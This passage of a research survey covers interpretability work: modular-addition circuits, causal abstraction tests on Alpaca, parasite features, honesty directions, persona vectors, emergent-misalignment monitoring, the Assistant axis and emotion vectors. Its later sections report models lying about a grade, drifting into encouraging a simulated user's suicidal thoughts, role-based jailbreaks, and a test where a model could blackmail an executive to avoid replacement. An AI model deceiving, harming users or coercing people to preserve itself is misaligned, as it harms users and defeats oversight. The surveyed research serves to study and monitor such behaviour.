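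The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, toward 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints fall on the line from 2 to 8. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices around it, contains the midpoint. Treating the two ends of a line alike requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

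The midpoint moves towards the centre as the two numbers get further apart, and near the centre the slices are hard to tell apart. The score therefore has an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a clock face, the pizza algorithm gives the right answer a score of 0.87 for 1 + 3, 0.26 for 1 + 6 and 0 for 1 + 7, while the clock algorithm always gives it a score of 1. A pizza network compensates for its low-scoring pairs by using additional circles, on which the numbers in those pairs are not opposite each other.

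Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from trained networks. With one circle left, the pizza network got 32.8% of sums right and failed completely at particular differences between a and b. With three circles it got 91.4% right, and with six it got them all. The clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's one-circle outputs, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

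When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two designs, the networks switched quite abruptly from pizza to clock. But only about a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers on clean circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

### A more abstract algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. The paper bases its account on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a hard remainder problem into easier ones. For example, to add 50 and 51 modulo 91, use 91 = 7 × 13. Modulo 7, the numbers are 1 and 2, which add up to 3. Modulo 13, they are 11 and 12, which add up to 10. The answer is 10, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3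 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

A prime number such as 59 or 113 can't be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with waves. Frequency 14 modulo 113 barely separates answers that are 8 apart, so it only narrows the choice to a group of answers. Frequency 35 groups the answers differently, and only the right answer is in the selected group at every frequency. On this account, clocks and pizzas compute each wave differently but combine the waves in the same way.

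McCracken and colleagues trained 6,000 networks to add modulo 59, 500 for each combination of three designs and four widths. A single wave described the signal entering most neurons, and the fit improved with width. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves in networks with up to four layers, accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. In one version of the theory, a network needs about as many frequencies as the natural logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, that is 4.7, close to the five that Nanda and colleagues had found.

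The networks count as sharing one algorithm partly because of how McCracken and colleagues define it. They acknowledge that any neuron that responds in a wave satisfies their theorem about groups of answers, so the theorem adds little to the finding that neurons respond in waves. Another experiment is more persuasive. They trained 5,000 networks to add modulo 66, which is not prime, and every design favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly, as the original theorem would suggest. The researchers don't know why networks with one layer of neurons and no learned codes for the numbers use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which is far more than its logarithm.

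Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise in practice. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own clock and pizza networks and examined the inputs to the neurons of one frequency. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the inputs formed the same disc of midpoints. This is good evidence that the two networks have more in common than their names suggest. But it concerns only the neurons' inputs, and Zhong and colleagues had found a difference at the output. When reduced to a single circle, one network failed on opposite numbers and the other did not.

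Other studies help explain why so many different networks end up with waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a wide enough network will almost certainly add correctly even if its neurons' waves start at random points, provided each neuron's outgoing weights match its incoming ones. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for square waves, so the waves need not be smooth. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same wave identities in a network that generates pictures of the answers.

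### What the shared description leaves out

Philosophers call the idea that different parts can carry out the same function multiple realisability. These networks all compute the same sums, so they share a function. Whether they share an algorithm depends on how much detail an algorithm includes. The description "combine several waves that each narrow down the answer" fits both the clock and the pizza, while "multiply the waves" fits only the clock. McCracken and colleagues place their solution at Marr's computational level, which is compatible with two procedures at the algorithmic level.

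The abstract description is better for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use. It can't predict that a damaged network will fail on numbers from opposite sides of the circle, because that failure depends on the midpoint. Intact clock and pizza networks both get every sum right, so their answers alone wouldn't reveal this weakness.

The choice of description also affects what researchers conclude about language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers as helices, which combine circles with a steady increase, and add them with the clock algorithm. The main evidence is that a helix for a + b appears in the models' activity and affects the answer. But a pizza network also produces waves for a + b, so finding them shows that a model represents the sum, but not how it computed it.

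Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. It does the addition using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal numbers, rather than by turning round a circle of twelve, even though it represents the months in a circle. Copying the relevant activity from "6+8=" into questions about months tended to make the model answer "February". The same 28 neurons in one layer do much of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

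This lower-level account explains the model's mistakes. For gaps of up to twelve months, Llama answered 82% of the questions correctly, and most of its errors came when the answer ran past December. If the model worked by rotating around a circle, those questions would be no harder than the rest. When the model named the wrong month, copying its activity into an addition problem still produced the right sum 63% of the time, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into the right month. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, warns that talk of "the" addition circuit hides such differences.

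### Many circuits, one rhythm

Neuroscientists have also found that different parts can produce the same function in the lobster's nervous system. A small group of nerve cells drives part of the lobster's stomach with the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths and each neuron five or six possible sets of internal properties, then ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

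About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. The researchers then compared the timing of each rhythm with recordings from 99 lobsters, and 452,516 circuits (2.2%) fell within the animals' range on all 15 measures. These circuits had little else in common, and six of their seven synapses could take any strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, from the second type of neuron to the third, was almost always weak. It is weak in real lobsters too, so an account of the rhythm that ignored every synaptic strength would leave out an important constraint.

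Real animals might use only a small part of the range that could work according to the simulation. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is an adequate way to find out how nervous systems are built. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many of the important properties vary two- to sixfold in experiments. The simulation allowed much more variation. A synapse could be missing, and its highest strength was at least 33 times its lowest nonzero strength.

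Hidden differences between animals can matter when conditions change. Marder's group exposed crabs whose circuits produce the same rhythm to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the animals coped well with large changes, but extreme changes made the rhythm crash, and the crashes revealed differences between circuits that had seemed alike. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also treats disturbance as a way to distinguish circuits that produce the same rhythm. Similarly, stripping a pizza network down to one circle exposed a weakness that its perfect score had hidden.

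## Comparing prices: testing whether a language model follows a proposed algorithm

Nanda and colleagues discovered the clock algorithm by examining a small network that could only add. A language model has billions of weights and performs many tasks, so researchers often propose an algorithm first and then test whether the model follows it. Different algorithms can give the same answers, as the clock and pizza algorithms do, so researchers also have to intervene inside the model to test this.

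Causal abstraction is a theory of what it takes to pass such a test. In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues treat both the algorithm and the network as systems of variables in which some variables determine others. A variable might be the digit carried in an addition algorithm or the activation of a neuron in a network. The algorithm explains the network if each of the algorithm's variables has a counterpart in the network, and changing the counterpart affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable would affect the algorithm's output.

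### The swap test

Suppose a model has to say whether a price is between 2 and 3 dollars. One possible algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, and answers Yes if both are true. To test whether the model follows this algorithm, researchers run it on a base prompt with a price of 2.50 and a source prompt with a price of 1.50. They take the part of the model's internal state that is supposed to correspond to one check, copy it from the source run into the base run, and let the model finish. Then they make the same swap in the algorithm and compare the two answers.

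| Check copied from the source | Above the lower limit? | Below the upper limit? | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True | True | Yes |
| "Above the lower limit" | False | True | No |
| "Below the upper limit" | True | True | Yes |

The last row matters as much as the one before it, because a swap that merely disrupted the model might change Yes to No in both rows. The algorithm would then fail the test.

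The two prompts can also have different ranges, which makes the test harder. Suppose the base price is 1.50 with a range of 2 to 3, and the source price is 7 with a range of 4 to 8. The source price is above its own lower limit, so copying the result of that check should change the base answer from No to Yes. If the researchers had accidentally copied the price instead, the answer would stay No, because 7 isn't between 2 and 3 either.

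Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by its interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = swaps after which the model and the algorithm agree / all swaps tried

If the model and the algorithm agree after 860 of 1,000 swaps, the score is 0.86. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that at a score of 1 the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and that a lower score measures how well it approximates the network. A score of 0.5 may not be evidence that the model follows the algorithm, because a model with two possible answers can match the algorithm half the time by chance.

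### Finding the checks inside Alpaca

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied the test to Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They knew of no earlier test of this kind on a large general-purpose model, though Alpaca, with 7 billion parameters, is far weaker than the models of 2026. They asked it to answer yes if an item's price was between two given amounts and no otherwise. The ranges were 2.50 to 7.50 dollars wide, because Alpaca made too many mistakes on narrower and wider ones. It answered 85% of the prompts correctly.

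At each layer, Alpaca's activation for a token is a list of 4,096 numbers, and there is no reason to expect a single one of them to represent the variable "above the lower limit". The example of neurons A and B, whose difference separated questions from statements, shows how to swap a variable spread over several numbers. The medium statement had A = 4 and B = 5, and the long question had A = 6 and B = 5. Copying only A from the question would give A = 6 and B = 5, which also changes the length. To change only the type of sentence, a researcher keeps the statement's sum, 9, and copies the question's difference, +1, which gives A = 5 and B = 4.

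Apart from a change of scale, describing A and B by their sum and difference is a rotation of the axes. Wu and colleagues' method learns a rotation of all 4,096 numbers that brings a variable's counterpart together in a block:

1. Rotate the activations of the base prompt and the source prompt.
2. Replace a block of the base prompt's rotated numbers with the source prompt's.
3. Rotate the result back and let Alpaca finish its answer.
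4. Compare this with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to make a match more likely.

The rotation contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers, while Alpaca's weights stay fixed. The method also learns the block's size. Successful blocks took up 5–10% of the space, or roughly 200 to 400 numbers. The researchers repeated the search at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

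### Four algorithms and their scores

Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

| Algorithm | What the researchers swapped | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | About 0.50 |
| Both limits | The result of either check | 0.86 | About 0.50 |
| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | About 0.60 |
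| Whole range | Both limits, as a single variable | 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The midpoint algorithm answers Yes if the price is within half the range's width of the midpoint. For a range of 2 to 3 dollars, the midpoint is 2.50 and half the width is 0.50. If researchers swap in a midpoint of 6.50, a price of 2.50 is 4 dollars away, so the answer should change to No. After such swaps, Alpaca often did not give the answer that the algorithm would give.

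The lower-limit and both-limits algorithms scored about as high as they could, since Alpaca's ordinary mistakes also reduce the score. The two are compatible, because the lower-limit algorithm still uses the upper limit but doesn't specify how the model checks it. It probably scored higher because searching for one variable is easier than searching for two. All four scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the best from three training runs and many locations.

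The both-limits algorithm scored 0.83 at layer 10, one or two tokens after the price, compared with 0.53 for a random rotation. Scores were low at the next few tokens and high again at the last one, where Alpaca gives its answer. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca finishes the checks soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the last token.

They then tested whether the learned rotations still worked when the prompts changed:

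| Test | Alpaca's accuracy | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 5.49 to 8.49, used to learn the rotation | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New range of 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant text before the instruction | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" as the answers | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The result for the new range is good evidence that the block holds the outcome of a comparison, since a block tied to particular prices would have failed. When the answers were "True" and "False", the scores dropped mainly in the top layers at the last token, which suggests that Alpaca produces the wording there. Rotations learned on an untrained copy of LLaMA scored up to 0.69 on the original prompts but 0 on all of these tests.

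On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, the both-limits algorithm still scored 0.71, with the high scores in similar places. Alpaca may therefore make the checks on these prompts too and make its mistake at a later step, but 0.71 is too low to rule out other explanations.

### Why an unrestricted mapping fits anything

Wu and colleagues allowed only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A researcher could use any reversible mapping between the activations and a new list of numbers, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

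1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts can.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

These conditions are fairly weak. Sutter and colleagues proved that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second condition. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activation. The third condition can fail in theory for models with large vocabularies, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice.

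The proof puts all the difficult computation into the mapping. Because of the second condition, an activation identifies the prompt that produced it, so the mapping can rewrite the activation as a list in which every entry, by itself, identifies the whole prompt. One entry is assigned to "above the lower limit". For the prompt with a price of 1.50 and a range of 2 to 3, this entry identifies the prompt, which is enough to determine that the check is false, even if the network never made the check.

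Now suppose a researcher copies this entry into the list for the price of 2.50. One entry now identifies the source prompt and the rest identify the base prompt. No real prompt produces this combination, so the mapping can turn it back into any unused activation. In the proof, the mapping turns it into one that makes the network answer No, as the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. With 1,000 prompts there are 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 such combinations, and the mapping can give each its own activation that produces the right answer. There are always enough activations because there are too many real numbers to fit in a numbered list, even an endless one.

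The mapping is then a giant lookup table, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the network reaches its own answers. But the proof shows only that such a mapping exists, and a researcher might never find it by training on a limited set of examples.

### Perfect scores for untrained models

To see whether this happens in practice, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network. They first tested this on a small network that receives two pairs of items and answers Yes if both pairs match or neither does. For the items 5, 5, 3, 8, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is No. One algorithm for this task checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

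With a rotation, this algorithm fitted the first two layers much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network held the two checks. With the more powerful mapping, it fitted all three layers almost perfectly, so the results no longer suggested a location. This mapping also scored over 80% on networks with random weights. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions doesn't necessarily show where the network represents each variable.

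In another task, two algorithms compute the same result in different ways, one as "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and the other as "Q and (P or R)". Rotations fitted the second algorithm better in the later layers, but the reversible network, which is the more powerful test, fitted both almost perfectly and so could not distinguish them.

In practice, the mappings could not do everything the proof allows. A third algorithm for the task with two pairs, which starts by storing a copy of the first item, scored about 50% with every kind of mapping. A mapping trained on only 1,000 examples matched this algorithm on over 99% of them, but with 1,280,000 examples the match never exceeded 55%. The mapping had memorised the small set without learning a general rule that worked for the large one.

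Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm checks which of the two people is giving and names the other. Only the two largest models learned the task, but with the powerful mapping, the algorithm fit untrained models of every size perfectly. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet with the most complex mapping, the algorithm fit it almost perfectly throughout training.

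### Restricting and testing the mapping

The simplest reply is to keep the mapping linear, as Wu and colleagues did. A linear mapping can rotate and stretch the space of activations but can't bend it, so it can't contain an answer table. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard note that neuroscientists commonly make the same choice. If a linear mapping can extract some information, a later part of the system can probably read it easily too. But some neuroscientists consider linear mappings too permissive, and others too restrictive.

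A linear mapping will miss any variable that a network represents in a more complicated way. Small recurrent networks have such representations, but in 2025 Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see more evidence of non-linearity, and they include the circles and helices that language models use for weekdays and numbers. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as non-linear. A circle is curved, but it lies in a flat plane, so researchers can use a rotation to isolate that plane and swap everything in it at once.

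Another reply is to test the mapping on cases unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the mapping on different sets of names, it no longer fitted the untrained Pythia model, but it still fitted the trained one perfectly. A mapping that only stores answers for particular names, such as Juana and Kristi, fails on new names, but one that relies on something the model computes can still work. The new cases have to be different enough, since testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem.

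Researchers can also prefer the algorithm that needs the simplest mapping. As the largest Pythia model learned the task, simpler and simpler mappings became sufficient, and the score from rotations rose roughly as the model's accuracy did. This suggests that a mapping's simplicity is informative. But if one algorithm scores 0.90 with a rotation and another scores 0.98 with a complicated mapping, researchers have no accepted rule for deciding how much extra complexity the extra 0.08 justifies. A powerful enough probe can memorise its answers, so researchers who use probes argued for years about the same trade-off without settling it.

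Testing on new cases is the most convincing of the three replies (restriction, new cases and simplicity) because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance how the network stores information.

### When a linear mapping misleads

Restricting the mapping doesn't remove the problem entirely. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that a linear mapping can connect two directions that are unrelated in the network. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other pushes the output towards a particular answer. They call the combination a parasite feature.

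Their example is a rule that no competent model follows, in which a verb is singular if its subject is male and plural if its subject is female ("The woman next to the counter are"). Suppose a model has a neuron that is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman" but connects to nothing, so it can't affect the output. Another direction makes the next verb plural when its strength is positive and singular when it is negative. Both subjects are singular, so its strength is −1 for each. A researcher now swaps the sum of the two numbers and keeps their difference, neuron minus direction:

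| Activity | Neuron | Verb direction | Sum | Difference | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" (base) | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | is |
| "Woman" (source) | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 | is |
| "Man" with the sum from "woman" | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | are |

The swap makes the verb plural because the rotation carried the difference in gender over to the verb direction. That connection doesn't exist in the model, though the swap makes it look as if the model used the subject's gender to choose the verb.

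The researchers produced this effect in Pythia-1b, an ordinary language model with no added neuron. Rotations alone had some effect, but it was much stronger when the mapping could also stretch and skew two of the rotated dimensions. No one would seriously propose the rule about gender, but researchers had thought it plausible that Llama-3.1-8B uses a variable for carrying the 1 when it adds 27 and 64. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this sum should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that passed the swap test.

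Two checks suggested that the supposed carry was a parasite. When the researchers removed the two dimensions from the model's activity, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence but not proof, because later parts of the model might have made up for the loss. The researchers also moved the activity to many points in the two dimensions and recorded each output. When a model really uses a variable, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, inputs already lie in the region that produces their normal output. But here the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The same information could even be used to shift answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry. Llama may still represent the carry in some other way.

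### Algorithms that cover only some inputs

A middling score can mean that an algorithm is roughly right for all inputs, or exactly right for some and wrong for others. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study of BERT, distinguished these cases. The researchers took 1,000 examples and linked each pair for which swaps in both directions agreed with the algorithm. They then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. The algorithm fits exactly within that group, and the group's size shows how widely the algorithm applies.

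*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) extends this idea by using different algorithms for different inputs. For example, a network that adds three numbers might begin by adding the first two on some inputs and the last two on others. Neither procedure would fit every input, but a combination could. In experiments with GPT-2 small, an early language model, combinations that explained a larger share of inputs were less accurate under swaps. An accuracy of 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many inputs the researchers left out.

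Scores also have sampling error. A score of 0.90 from 1,000 randomly chosen swaps has a margin of error of about 0.02. That margin understates the uncertainty if researchers look at the results before choosing further swaps or deciding when to stop. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops evaluations that stay valid when researchers do this.

### What Alpaca's high score supports

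The proof about unrestricted mappings does little to weaken the Alpaca result. Wu and colleagues used rotations, which scored far above random ones and kept their scores when the range, the surrounding text and the answer words changed. An answer table would have failed those tests. The results are good evidence that Alpaca's activity contains information about which side of each limit a price is on, and that changing the associated block changes the answer as it would in the two-check algorithm. They are weaker evidence against the midpoint and whole-range algorithms, because a rotation could miss a midpoint or range that Alpaca stores non-linearly.

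A parasite feature is harder to rule out. Suppose one direction in Alpaca separates prices by the lower limit, and an unrelated direction pushes the answer towards Yes or No. A rotation that combined them could produce the expected answer in every swap of the lower-limit check. Copying "true" into a prompt whose price is below the range would change the answer from No to Yes, and copying "false" into one whose price is inside the range would change it from Yes to No. In all other cases the answer would stay the same, as it should. Tests on new ranges might not expose the problem, because both directions would still work.

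Removing the block could help to show whether Alpaca uses the lower-limit check. If it does, Alpaca should start to misjudge prices below the range while still rejecting prices above it. If its answers stay the same, the block probably contributes little to how Alpaca normally compares prices.

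## Honesty and character traits as directions in a model's activity

Wu and colleagues had a precise algorithm for comparing prices, so they could look for its variables inside Alpaca. Nobody has a comparable algorithm for honesty, flattery or desperation, but researchers can still look for a direction in a model's activity that separates its honest answers from its dishonest ones, and use that direction to monitor or change the model's behaviour.

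Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named this approach in *Representation Engineering*. They modelled it on the Hopfieldian, or population, view in neuroscience and chose not to focus on single neurons and connections.

### How researchers find and use a direction

The method has three steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the trait but in little else. For honesty, Zou and colleagues put the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest.
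2. Run the model on each prompt and record its activations.
3. Subtract the activations in each pair and find the direction that the differences have in common.

The simplest way to do step 3 is to average the differences. Suppose a model's activation is a list of only three numbers:

| Statement | Told to be honest | Told to be dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Iron is a metal" | (4, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 2) | (3, −1, 0) |
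| "Paris is in France" | (3, 0, 5) | (2, 1, 5) | (1, −1, 0) |

The average difference is (2, −1, 0). The third number depends on the topic, so it cancels out within each pair.

Researchers read honesty from an activation by measuring its strength along this direction. The honest activations give 7 and 6, and the dishonest ones give 0 and 3. A new activation of (2, 2, 7) gives 4 − 2 = 2, which is closer to the dishonest average of 1.5 than to the honest average of 6.5.

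Researchers steer the model towards honesty by adding the direction to its activation. This changes (2, 2, 7) to (4, 1, 7) and raises the reading from 2 to 7. Subtracting the direction steers the model away from honesty. Researchers can also remove the direction by subtracting just enough of it to bring the reading to zero, which here gives (1.2, 2.4, 7).

### The honesty experiment

The direction that Zou and colleagues found predicted with over 90% accuracy whether new examples included an instruction to be honest or dishonest. But it might have been detecting the instruction itself, so they also tried situations that gave the model a reason to lie without telling it to. In one, a student with a D− has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and has to report the grade. The model answered that it would admit to the D−. When the researchers asked what it would do if it had to avoid a bad grade,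 it claimed a B+, and their lie detector, which adds up readings from 20 layers, responded more strongly.

The detector also responded when the model was only discussing lies, such as when it considered whether a grade was high enough to raise suspicion. A similar detector for immorality responded to the words "use the gun" in a harmless answer. These directions therefore seem to respond to the topic of dishonesty or violence as well as to the model's own conduct. The examples don't show how often the detectors are wrong.

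Zou and colleagues ran a larger test on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions. Three versions of Llama 2 averaged 32% under the usual method, which takes the answer the model gives the highest probability. When the researchers instead chose the answer with the highest reading along a truthfulness direction, the average rose to between 57% and 61%, depending on which of three small sets of examples they had used to find the direction. The similar results from different sets are good evidence that the direction is not an artifact of a few prompts.

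They concluded that the models often knew the right answer and were dishonest about it. That goes further than the evidence, since a model can give a popular misconception a high probability just because people often write it. The test shows that the models contained information about truth and that the usual ranking made little use of it.

Steering gives some evidence about whether a model uses an honesty direction. Adding a fixed honesty direction to the 13-billion-parameter model raised its score from 35.9% to 42.4%. A method that calculates a new direction for every input raised it to 54.0%, but needs more than three times as much computation.

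Zou and colleagues recommend four kinds of test: whether a direction predicts the trait, whether adding it changes behaviour, whether removing it does damage, and whether putting it back repairs the damage. A direction can pass one test and fail another. They compared several ways of finding a direction for how desirable a situation is. The direction that predicted best had little or no effect when they added it to the model. Another predicted well and changed behaviour when added, but the model did about as well without it. Their honesty experiments relied mainly on the first two tests, so they provide less evidence about whether the model needs the direction.

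### Persona vectors and further training

In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues automated the method for character traits, including evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up). They called the resulting directions persona vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. The vector is the average activation when the model shows the trait minus the average when it doesn't.

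Researchers can use persona vectors to detect unwanted effects of fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. For example, fine-tuning a model on harmful medical advice can make it give dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether trait directions can give warning of this. Before fine-tuning, they found seven directions in each of four models, including directions for honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction. They then used the seven measurements to estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers.

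They tested this monitor on 468 saved versions of the models, fine-tuned on data not used to build it. They counted a version as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which was true of 217 versions. The monitor missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions (about four) and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones (about five). The result is impressive, but the versions came from only 36 training runs, so they were not independent.

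The monitor had to use the whole pattern of seven measurements because a single direction could not separate some cases. Most of the movement was along one axis, towards less harmlessness and more power-seeking, but in two of the models, training on ordinary mathematics problems moved the activity the same way, though less far. Two versions of Llama had moved equally far along the axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%.

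*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) suggests why. It compares 24 copies of one model, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. About half the length of each copy's direction came from an axis that all 24 shared, which seems to reflect fine-tuning in general. Even after that axis was removed, traits that looked like opposites in behaviour, such as caring for humans and acquiring resources, were no more opposed in the model's activity than random pairs.

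### Side effects of steering

Persona vectors can also help prevent a trait from developing. In preventative steering, researchers add the trait's vector during fine-tuning and stop afterwards. If the training examples call for a reading of 7 and the model gives 2, the vector supplies the missing 5, so the weights need to change less. Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved the model's scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

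Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, checked whether it also left safety unchanged. They fine-tuned three models on examples of hallucination while adding the hallucination vector at various strengths, then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Compliance without steering | Compliance with the strongest steering | Hallucination score with the strongest steering |
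|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector reduced harmful compliance far more than it reduced hallucination, while MMLU scores barely changed. The vector may mix hallucination with willingness to comply. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have weakened the models' refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. Each result comes from a single run, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

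This side effect was mostly welcome, but others may not be. When Tang and colleagues steered Llama against sycophancy, its compliance rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on one safety test and fell from 8.5% to about 6.5% on another. Steering can also affect scores on ability tests. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (2026) reports an average effect of about 12% for openness and extraversion, compared with 4% for neuroticism.

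### The Assistant axis

A chatbot usually plays a helpful assistant, but the same model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured where this default character sits among the others. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They then averaged each model's activations for each role.

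The main difference between the roles was much the same in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average across the roles.

Steering a model away from the Assistant persona made it more likely to identify as the character it was told to play. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

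Models also drifted along the axis without steering. They stayed near the Assistant in simulated conversations about coding and writing, but moved away when users disclosed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent drift, the researchers set a minimum reading, τ, and corrected the activation **h** only when its reading fell below this:

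**h** ← **h** − **v** × min(**h** · **v** − τ, 0)

Here **v** is the axis, scaled to a length of 1. If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) is −3, so the formula adds 3**v** and raises the reading to 5. If the reading is 6, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that used a role to get round the model's safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the best settings using the same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

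The name "Assistant axis" fits the evidence better than "harmlessness axis" would. Distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon was more harmful. Lu and colleagues also doubt that a straight line captures everything about the Assistant, and some of its character may be in the weights but not in the activations they measured.

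### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied the approach to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. They had it write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and averaged its activations over each set. They subtracted the mean across all emotions from each average, then removed the main patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

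The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In a message from a user who reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams raised the "terrified" reading in later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message.

The researchers then steered an early version of the model in a test where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair.

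| Steering | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
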